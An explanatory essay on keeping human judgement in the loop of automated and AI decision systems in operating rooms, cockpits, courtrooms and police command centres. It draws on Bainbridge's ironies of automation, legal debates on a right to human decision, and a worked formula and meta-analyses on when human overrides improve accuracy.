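# Where human judgement must stay in the loop in operating rooms, cockpits, courtrooms and police command centres

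## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Surgeons, pilots, judges and police commanders now work with systems that measure, calculate, recommend and sometimes act on their own. In all four professions, rules and custom usually give the person the final say when person and machine disagree. Psychologists and engineers were already arguing about such arrangements in the mid-twentieth century, first over air traffic control and later over industrial plants.

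A surgeon is removing a tumour near the base of the skull. A navigation system tracks the tip of her instrument and shows its position on a scan taken before the operation. On the screen the tip is still well inside the tumour, but through the microscope she sees, just ahead of it, a pale strand that looks to her like a nerve. Either the display or her reading of the strand could be wrong. Tissue shifts once a surgeon opens the skull and starts cutting, so the scan may no longer match the patient, but a tumour can also stretch and flatten the structures around it until even an experienced surgeon misreads them. Her judgement takes effect here because the instrument goes where her hand goes. If the instrument had a motor that cut out whenever the tip crossed a boundary on the scan, the motor's limit would override her judgement in the same disagreement. Even if the boundary was in the wrong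 place, she couldn't go further unless the manufacturer had given her a switch to turn the limit off.

### Four stages of a decision

The two instruments differ in which parts of the work they automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The plain navigation system gathers position data and analyses them to place a dot on a scan, but leaves the choosing and acting to the surgeon. The motorised version also does a small part of the choosing and acting, which is enough to override her.

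An autopilot that holds a heading performs all four stages, since it reads the sensors, works out the error, picks a correction and moves the control surfaces. The software behind a court's risk score (a number or category for how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court) does the analysis. A judge then decides, and court and jail staff carry out the decision. In a police command centre, software may rank the incoming calls while a dispatcher decides which car to send. Both the court and police software are decision support, which informs or recommends but does not act.

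Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale for the choosing stage. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it narrows the options, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the top, it acts without regard to the person. They thought the scale was useful because automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. A judge who makes the whole choice herself may still have given up a good deal of control if someone else's software determined what information she saw and how much each item counted.

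### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" mark the step on that scale from approving to vetoing. With a human in the loop, the machine does nothing until the person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In fully automatic operation, nobody approves the machine's actions or watches to stop them. A quick way to tell the first two arrangements apart is to ask whether the work would continue if the person fell asleep. It would continue, errors included, only with a human on the loop.

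The crew's role can change during a single flight. They may fly the take-off by hand, monitor the autopilot through the cruise, and take back the controls to land. Each transfer of control between person and machine is a handover.

These labels describe the person's position relative to the loop, but are vague about what the person can do from there. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to make them more precise with a tool from the theory of computation, a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source, in this case a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to hit an emergency stop does not count as a real query.

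They then sort arrangements by how many real queries the machine puts to the person. If there are none, the person can let the process run or halt it, which they call trivial monitoring. If there is exactly one, it comes at the end, and the person's answer is the output. If there are more, possibly without limit, the person and machine pass the work back and forth. Their example is a route planner, which can offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to pick from, or work through the trip with the driver, starting with the choice of destination.

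By this test, many people who are officially in the loop are only monitoring. An official who can only approve or refuse a single recommendation is in the loop by the ordinary definition, but has no more influence on the content of the answer than the driver with one route. "Trivial" is a harsh word for that, and Chiodo and colleagues grant that the power to halt can be a crucial safeguard. Its value depends on what happens after the person says no. A surgeon who stops cutting can usually take a minute to think. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, gives an aircraft in flight as its example of a process that a person must stabilise because it cannot be shut down. A judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone has not halted anything, because the person stays in jail in the meantime.

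Chiodo and colleagues also argue that the arrangements with the most real queries have the most potential for safety. They base this argument on what is computable, and they concede that people do not behave like the abstract source of answers in the theory. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from 2²⁰ options, a little over a million, but a person can manage only the questions. The formalism also does not cover how answering questions all day affects the quality of a person's answers.

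### From being present to being able to change the outcome

To change an outcome, a person needs time, information, competence and authority.

Time is the easiest to check. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Manual shut-down was workable only where the process could run without intervention for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. Faster machines leave less time for this. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes military targeting software that has cut the time from detection to strike from hours to minutes or even seconds, while a person nominally keeps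 the final decision.

A human in the loop needs a sense of what the process is doing as well as the readings on a screen. Bainbridge described plant operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this sense. They used the time to form predictions and half-made decisions, which somebody who has to take over suddenly doesn't have. An automatic controller can also hide a slow fault by continually correcting for it, which keeps the readings steady until the fault outgrows the correction.

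Competence is the ability to tell a wrong output from a right one and to do something better when the output is wrong. In most of the cases here, a competent person must be able, or nearly able, to do the task themselves.

Authority is the power to put a decision into effect, and it depends partly on who is watching. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators could override the machine at any time, but the managers' presence deterred them. A reviewer whose supervisor treats every override as a mistake is in a similar position, even if the procedure manual allows overrides.

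Plenty of time does not make up for missing information. A judge who cannot find out what went into a risk score is no better placed to assess it after a second week. Chiodo and colleagues' catalogue of failures covers much the same conditions. It includes too little reaction time, incomplete or incomprehensible outputs, insufficient training and insufficient power. They also report conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024, two of which concern the will. The overseer must have the self-control to act on her own judgement, and her intentions must fit the purpose of the oversight. This is a fair addition, because a surgeon can have the time, information, skill and authority to overrule the machine and still go along with it through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

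The Straits Times column ends by claiming that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of it. It offers no measurement, but the claim is plausible because an organisation that believes somebody is checking has less reason to pay for another safeguard.

### Four settings compared

The settings differ in which of these conditions is likely to be missing. The comparison below is rough, and each row has exceptions.

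| Setting | Time to decide | Way back from a wrong decision | Does the right answer become known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room | Seconds to minutes; the surgeon can often pause | None for a cut nerve; a second operation may repair other errors | Often, from laboratory results, later scans and the patient's recovery |
| Cockpit | Seconds in an emergency, much longer in the cruise | Good while height and fuel last, then none | Usually, from flight recorders and investigations |
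| Courtroom | Minutes to weeks | Appeal or review, but nobody can give back time in jail | Only for people whom the judge releases |
| Police command centre | Seconds for an urgent call, days for a patrol plan | A dispatcher can redirect a car; force, once used, is final | Often not; a quiet street may owe nothing to the patrol |

Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback about whether it was effective. A pilot who misjudges an approach finds out within the minute, but a judge who detains somebody never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Twenty years on the bench may therefore build less skill at this prediction than twenty years of practice would in another job. In the cockpit, the obvious worry is whether the human has enough time. Judges usually have more time, but it is doubtful whether they have enough information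 and competence.

### Fitts's list and Bainbridge's ironies

A group of ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote a research plan for American air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They considered two designs. One was a fully automatic system with a person serving chiefly as monitor, and the other put people in charge and gave them good equipment for analysing, transmitting and displaying data. To help choose, they listed what people and machines each did better. On their list, people had the advantage in detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage of information and inductive reasoning, among other things, while machines had it in speed, power, routine work, short-term storage, deduction and doing several things at once. Read literally, the Fitts list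 is a rule for giving each task to whichever does it better.

The human column is now dated, because programs that learn from examples work by induction and image-recognition systems do a good deal of detecting and perceiving. It compared people only with the machines of 1951. Two other remarks in the same summary have lasted better. The first is that an operator who does less than an automatic system in normal conditions may outperform it in a disaster, because people cope more flexibly with overload and unforeseen problems. In the second, Fitts and colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. They also asked engineers to consider machines that monitor people and block their dangerous mistakes. These judgements were expert opinion, and Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report,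 wrote in his foreword that readers might dispute them and that experiments could settle them.

Thirty-two years later Bainbridge explained why dividing the work by such a list tends to go wrong. A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates everything he can. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is likely to include the hardest parts of the job, and must also watch the machine and step in when it fails. Automating the easy parts also takes away the operator's practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few movements, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and sets the process swinging around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so after a long spell of watching, the expert may handle the plant like a beginner. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the task calls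 for more skill than usual. Later writers call this loss of skill deskilling. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have them.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. She observed that making the operator keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

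Her most serious objection is that the operator who must check the computer's decisions has "an impossible task". The plant's owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Beyond control rooms, the half-hour limit matters in cockpits and command centres, where people watch for rare events, but hardly at all for a judge who takes up one case at a time. A judge can easily face the impossible task of checking a computer that calculates better than she does, at least where she has only the score and the file from which the software produced it. This is less of a problem for the surgeon, because she has a view of the nerve that the computer lacks, and a person with her own evidence can catch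 an error without being better at the calculation.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if management rejected that idea. She also argued that if a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a reassessment three decades later that drew on case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained. Her last irony is that the automated systems that work best, and so need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in keeping that person able to step in.

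## Reasons for and against giving a person the final say

Keeping a person able to overrule a machine takes money, practice and time, so an organisation needs a reason to do it. Many governments already accept that there is one. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of requiring human review, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the governments and regional bodies that have endorsed such review for important automated decisions. Some of the usual reasons assume that the person will decide more accurately than the machine, so they weaken as machines improve. Others would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any person.

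### Arguments about getting the decision right

One argument for giving a person the final say is that people write rules and train machines before they have seen every case, so some later case will fit the rule but call for a different answer. A person can notice this and depart from the rule. Aristotle made this argument about written law and called the correction equity. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust it.

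A person who is allowed to depart from a rule in unusual cases may also depart from it in ordinary ones. The main argument against discretion is the unwanted variation in human judgements, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise in their 2021 book of that name. Fairness requires treating like cases alike, but two professionals with the same file often reach different answers, and one professional may answer differently on different days. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same inputs, so letting a person overrule it brings back the variation it had removed.

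American federal sentencing offers some evidence against giving judges the final say. Judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court began to let them depart from the guidelines in 2005. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) cites studies showing that differences between judges then rose sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some of those studies also found wider racial disparities. The added variation is not necessarily bad, because judges might have been responding to real differences between offenders, but Huq doubts that they were, and the racial gaps between similar defendants make his doubt reasonable.

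A defender of discretion can reply that a consistent formula may still be inaccurate. If it leaves out a relevant fact, it will get every case where that fact matters wrong in the same way. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also argue that people deciding badly does not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They may be right, but this is not an argument that people predict better than machines.

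Delay is a separate objection, and it holds even where the person would decide better given enough time. In some emergencies the harm grows every second, and a person takes longer than a machine to look, think and act. People can die while the machine waits for approval, even if the person always approves. For this reason, Bainbridge calls for automatic responses to failures that unfold in seconds. One answer is to give the person a veto instead of requiring approval, though a veto helps little when the person has no time to use it. By 2016 more than thirty countries had air, rocket or missile defences with a mode in which the machine acts under human supervision, according to a report that Crootof and colleagues cite.

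### Answerability and the moral crumple zone

Even if the machine decides better than a person, it will cause some harm, and people will want somebody to answer for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this difficulty the responsibility gap. It is fair to hold somebody responsible only for what she could foresee and control, but a machine that goes on learning in use may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Nobody is then responsible for some of the harm it does. Matthias thought it unrealistic to close the gap by giving up such machines. Supporters of a human final say propose to close it by having a person make each decision, so that there is always someone to hold responsible.

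Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 work on the "moral crumple zone" offers a counterargument. A person in a highly automated system may have little control over what happens but still be the one closest to the accident, often with her hands on the controls or her signature on the form. The blame therefore tends to fall on her rather than on the people who designed, bought or installed the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

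Crootof and colleagues give the example of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither of two helmsmen saw that the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It also decided to spend almost $500 million over the next decade fitting its destroyers with an altered version of the system.

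Giving a person the final say closes the responsibility gap only if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. Otherwise the gap remains, but it is hidden because someone who is not at fault appears responsible. The Straits Times column mentions a report that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Whether this makes a senior engineer answerable for the changes or just someone to blame depends largely on how many she has to read in a day.

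More human involvement does not fully solve the problem either. Chiodo and colleagues argue that it brings an unavoidable trade-off. When person and machine pass the work back and forth many times, it becomes easier to explain how they reached the result, but harder to say who was responsible for it. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article on AI and liability, proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, whose choices shape an AI product before anyone uses it. This would give an injured person someone to sue, but it would not fully answer Matthias. A court can make a company pay for harm that nobody foresaw, but moral blame for such harm is harder to justify.

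### The right to a human decision

Many lawyers believe that the state owes people more than a correct result. They argue that it must respect the people about whom it makes grave decisions, which includes listening to them, giving them reasons and leaving room for mercy. In their view, only somebody who understands reasons can do these things, so a person must make the decision, or at least be free to change it after hearing from whoever it affects. Lee Bygrave, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, attributed the European Union's limits on automated decisions to the fear that a person's "data shadow" would take the place of the person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation now gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

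Huq illustrates the appeal of such a right with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq argues that even a case like Taylor's does not support a general right to a human decision. He first notes that people choose the data and design of every such machine, so every decision already has a human element. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires somebody to review the case after the machine has classified the person.

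Huq then tests the reasons for requiring human review. He thinks accuracy is a poor reason, because the law does not promise a correct result in every case. The standard of reasonable doubt accepts that courts will convict some innocent people. He argues that the error rate of the whole system is what matters, and a human reviewer may add more errors than she removes. He finds dignity a weak reason too, because an official who judges somebody in a few minutes, airs her failings and perhaps takes a dislike to her may humiliate her more than a machine would. Mercy cannot support a right to human review, he argues, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

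He treats mercy too quickly. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but she may still have a claim that somebody with the power to grant one should read her petition.

Huq's longest argument concerns people who, like Taylor, have relevant information that the machine lacks. A reviewer who hears from them will also hear from people whom the machine refused correctly, and some of those people will persuade the reviewer to overrule it. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. He expects wealth, education or social class to be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. Each undeserved success also does harm, such as when somebody released on bail commits a violent crime or a needier applicant misses out on a benefit. If a machine repeatedly fails to account for a relevant fact, he would rather its makers improve the data, because that helps everyone, not only those who appeal.

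This is a strong argument against letting officials second-guess predictions, but a weaker one against letting them correct records. The information about Taylor was wrong, so she had no need to dispute the formula. An official can usually check a record more easily than judge whether a stranger will behave well. Improving the data a year later would not have got Taylor housing in the meantime.

Some critics object that machines assess people by group statistics instead of their own conduct. Huq gives this objection some weight where the state has to establish what somebody did. A penalty based on statistics alone would fall on people whether or not they committed the act, so it would give them no reason to avoid committing it. He sees no comparable problem with predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court.

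Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that has sound training data and meets ordinary standards of performance. He would not use machines where data are too scarce or where the decision has a moral component. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on his article, summarizes this as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

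Machines can also produce reasons more easily now than when Huq wrote. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for generative AI to read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment cases and recommend a ruling, with its own analysis. A claimant might get fuller written reasons this way than from a busy official, but it is hard to call the process a hearing if nobody has weighed what she said.

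### Public acceptance and borrowed legitimacy

The argument from acceptance is that a person should take part in public decisions because these work well only if people accept them, and people accept them more readily when a person takes part. This applies even if the person is no better than the machine at anything and the machine would have reached the same result. *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind review for general readers, reports that a growing number of studies support the claim that human involvement increases acceptance. People tend to think that a human will consider their circumstances, explain the decision and take responsibility, and that a human is easier to persuade.

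Human involvement may affect legitimacy less than it appears to. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that a legal decision seemed less legitimate as AI played a larger part in it. However, people cared far more about whether the data had been gathered specifically for that decision or aggregated by a third party. Seeking public acceptance can also lead to worse decisions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, community pressure led the city to return to human choices, which found far fewer of them. In-Mind and The Regulatory Review suggest that public preferences may change as people get used to AI.

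The policy scholar Ben Green raised a deeper objection to human oversight policies in a 2022 paper. Officials often add a reviewer to make a controversial algorithm acceptable, but the reviewer may be unable to correct its faults. The policy then gives a poor tool legitimacy it has not earned. In-Mind makes the same point about a hospital, where a doctor's approval does not make a diagnosis more accurate but may increase the patient's trust in it.

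Nevada's plan shows how a human reviewer's role could become nominal. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the recommendation signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. This makes agreeing much less trouble, even though the referee keeps the final say.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The reviewers probably helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure exactly how much. Although nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still false, the state responded to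 a class action by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

One could reply to Green that Michigan needed better reviewers with more time. He would not rule that out, but he thinks an institution should have to justify using an algorithm, and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. This seems fair, since the alternative is to test the oversight on the people whom the algorithm accuses.

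### Nine jobs for the person in the loop

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the person in the loop only as a corrector of errors. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a policymaker might have in mind, and one person may fill several at once. They discuss what some of the roles require; the other entries in the last column below are inferences from their descriptions.

| Role | What the person does | What the person needs |
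|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, fits the output to the case, counters bias | Power to change the result, and grounds for doing so |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Practice, and time to act |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Insight into how the machine reached its output |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person with respect | Time to listen |
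| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Control over it, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about automation | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Power to hold it up |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Only to be present |
| Interface | Passes information between the machine and its users | Familiarity with both |

These needs can conflict. An official who explains decisions well must understand the machine but need not have the power to change anything, and without that power she can't correct errors. Somebody who is good at correcting errors may work fastest from the file alone, which leaves the affected person without a hearing. A person whose role is to add friction is there to slow the process down. Regulators could require human approval of individual trades to slow high-frequency trading, but the same slowness would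 be disastrous in somebody who has to take over a failing aircraft.

Job protection is often an unstated motive when professionals argue that they must stay to catch the machine's mistakes. Sometimes they are right that they are needed, but a better machine might also deal with those mistakes. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes the spread of American bills with human-in-the-loop provisions, which unions and labour advocates regard as vital protection against job losses. One that has become law in Washington State will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but a physician who is there for that reason may do nothing for patients, and Crootof and colleagues warn that some protected doctors could even harm more of them.

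One recommendation is that lawmakers state which role they want the person to fill, because otherwise nobody can tell whether she is succeeding. For example, a law might require an alert human at the wheel of an automated truck to correct errors, to preserve a driver's job or to bear liability. Each purpose would call for different training and a different cab.

### A bail decision and a collision warning

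A judge at a bail hearing uses her own judgement and a risk score to decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. If she has the final say only because she predicts better than the score, evidence that the score is more accurate would weaken her authority. She may still have an advantage in particular cases, such as when the defendant has found a permanent address that isn't in his record yet.

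The other arguments for giving a judge the final say do not depend on her predictions. The defendant can tell her that the record is wrong, and she can give him reasons that his lawyer can challenge on appeal. Somebody must also decide how much risk justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted, which is a moral question that a more accurate score would not answer. A legislature could settle part of it in advance by setting a threshold, though it would have to foresee the cases in which the threshold would be unjust. These arguments support having a judge listen, correct mistakes and explain her decision much more than they support letting her replace a good estimate with her own hunch about who looks dangerous.

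Some reasons for giving a person the final say do not apply to a collision warning, when two aircraft are converging and the equipment tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Nobody's conduct is being judged, so there is no need for a hearing or mercy. Crootof and colleagues make a similar point about incoming missiles, which have no dignity for a human decision to protect. The public may want a pilot in the cockpit, but that is no reason for the pilot to ignore the warning. If the equipment fails, its manufacturer, the airline and the regulator can answer for it.

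Accuracy and time can count against giving a person the final say. A pilot who receives a collision warning has seconds to act, and if she descends when told to climb, she may hit the other aircraft as it descends. She should obey the warning unless she has good evidence that it is wrong or that following it would be more dangerous. If the equipment is reliably better than pilots in those seconds, there is no case for giving her the final say over an ordinary warning. A defendant at a bail hearing would still need a person to hear him, however accurate the risk score became.

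## When a human override improves the decision

Accuracy is the most easily quantified argument for giving a person the final say. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the machine recommends or does. It improves the result when the machine was wrong and worsens it when the machine was right. A reviewer's value therefore depends on how many errors the machine makes, how often she corrects them, and how often she overrides decisions that were right.

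### The condition for a two-way decision

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a disease. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Let *d* be the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she spoils. After her review, the correct decisions are the right outputs she left alone plus the wrong ones she corrected:

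final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without her, accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting *a* from the formula leaves (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*, so review helps only if

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors (*d* = 50%) and changes one in twenty correct outputs to wrong ones (*f* = 5%), so she is ten times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The table shows how her overrides affect 10,000 decisions by machines of different accuracy.

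| Machine's accuracy | Wrong outputs | Errors she corrects | Right outputs she spoils | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 495 | 94.55% |

Her skill is the same in every row. She raises the weakest machine's accuracy by six percentage points and the middle one's by half a point, but lowers the best one's by almost four and a half points, because it makes so few errors that she spoils more right answers than she corrects wrong ones. Her overrides stop helping once the machine is about 90.9% accurate. In general, overrides improve accuracy only if *d* divided by *f* exceeds the odds that the machine is right, which are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. If she still caught half of the best machine's errors, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right outputs to improve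 on it.

A reviewer who overrides at random has a *d* equal to her *f*, and helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. A reviewer who ignores the machine and decides every case herself replaces its accuracy with her own. If the machine is more accurate than she is, she can improve on its decisions only if she knows when to defer to it.

Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals call *d* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. They treat how well someone can tell a signal from noise and how readily she reports one as separate questions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, cites work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker that applies this approach to human oversight. Telling a reviewer to be more sceptical will usually raise both *d* and *f*, which may make her decisions worse. To raise *d* without raising *f*, she needs better evidence about which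 outputs are wrong.

### When one kind of error costs more

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If *C* is the average harm from an error the reviewer corrects and *K* the average harm from one she introduces, review is worth having when (1 − *a*)*dC* > *afK*. With the 99% machine and the same reviewer, the errors she corrects must be more than 9.9 times as harmful, on average, as the ones she introduces.

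A rare catastrophe can push the average that high. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which a language model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed on the opposite side of the brain. The two conditions need fundamentally different treatment. The test used a single scan, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

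Suppose the 99% machine makes one such mistake among the 50 that the reviewer corrects in 10,000 scans. Suppose each of the 495 errors she introduces leads only to an unnecessary second scan, and each of her other 49 corrections is only as valuable as avoiding one such scan. Her review then does more good than harm if mistreating the stroke is worse than 446 unnecessary scans. Most people would say it is, even though her review lowers accuracy from 99% to 94.55%.

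The argument works only if the reviewer's errors are milder than the machine's. If one in fifty of the errors she introduces were also a catastrophe, she would cause about ten catastrophes for every one she prevented. A hospital can guard against this by letting her override only in the cautious direction, so that she can order another scan but can't cancel one. A pilot responding to a collision warning has no cautious direction to choose, because climbing and descending can both be fatal. The reviewer must also catch the catastrophe, and a *d* of 50% on ordinary mistakes doesn't guarantee that she will.

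### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones if she has information that the machine lacks. For example, a surgeon might see a nerve through the microscope, or a judge might hear about a defendant's new address. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* includes this understanding of context among the human strengths in its framework for combining people and AI.

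She must also give the information the right weight. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026) cites a finding by Balakrishnan and colleagues that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice naively. A judge could easily count a defendant's criminal record against him a second time when the risk score already includes it.

A reviewer who works from the same file as the machine may still improve decisions if her errors differ from the machine's. Suppose each is right in 90% of cases. If they are wrong on the same cases, she will never correct anything. If their errors are independent, both will be right in 81% of cases, both will be wrong in 1%, and they will disagree in 18%. Each is right in half of the disagreements, so if she always chooses her own answer, accuracy stays at 90%, the same as if she always accepted the machine's. But if she can pick the right answer in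 70% of the disagreements, accuracy rises to 93.6%. To benefit from their different errors, she needs some sense of when her own answer is the weaker one.

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes a study in which a clinician and one language model together diagnosed more accurately than either alone. Groups that combined medical students with language models did better than groups of clinicians. A likely explanation is that people and models make different errors.

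That independence is easy to lose, and an assistant that repeats a clinician's diagnosis will also repeat any mistakes in it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports on a 2026 trial of a diagnostic assistant. The assistant's own analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when it went first and in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answer.

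### What the experiments found

Testing whether a person and a machine do better together requires results for the person alone, the machine alone and the pair. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results.

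People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). This loss is small by the usual conventions, but it means that on average the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

The loss occurred mainly in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pair did somewhat better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the machine doing the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each produced a complete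 answer, and the person then chose between them.

A later example of a creation task comes from intensive care, where doctors must write explanations of end-of-life care. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated physician-revised AI drafts as more medically valid than texts by either physicians or AI alone. The study used written scenarios in one centre, and raters judged the quality of the texts rather than their effect on families.

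Relative ability mattered even more than the type of task. The human and AI together did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The condition predicts this pattern if reviewers' *d* and *f* stay about the same while *a* rises. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust themselves.

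Cabrera and colleagues gave people an AI that was 73% accurate to help them with several tasks. On their own, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. With the AI they reached 69%, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every output. At classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any of its right answers to wrong ones.

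Most of the systems in those experiments are now obsolete. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Human–AI pairs again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only the 171 effects from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The exact numbers therefore call for some caution, but the overall pattern matches the earlier one even though the two sets of studies barely overlap.

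In the newer data, pairs did better when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it favours dividing the work over having a person check all of it. It also fits the earlier suggestion that AI should do only the parts of a decision that it is clearly better at.

### Doctors and newer systems

Medicine has the most recent evidence, and much of it agrees. In 2025 Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies of people working with AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026), they found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the same review slightly more favourably: AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often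 than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

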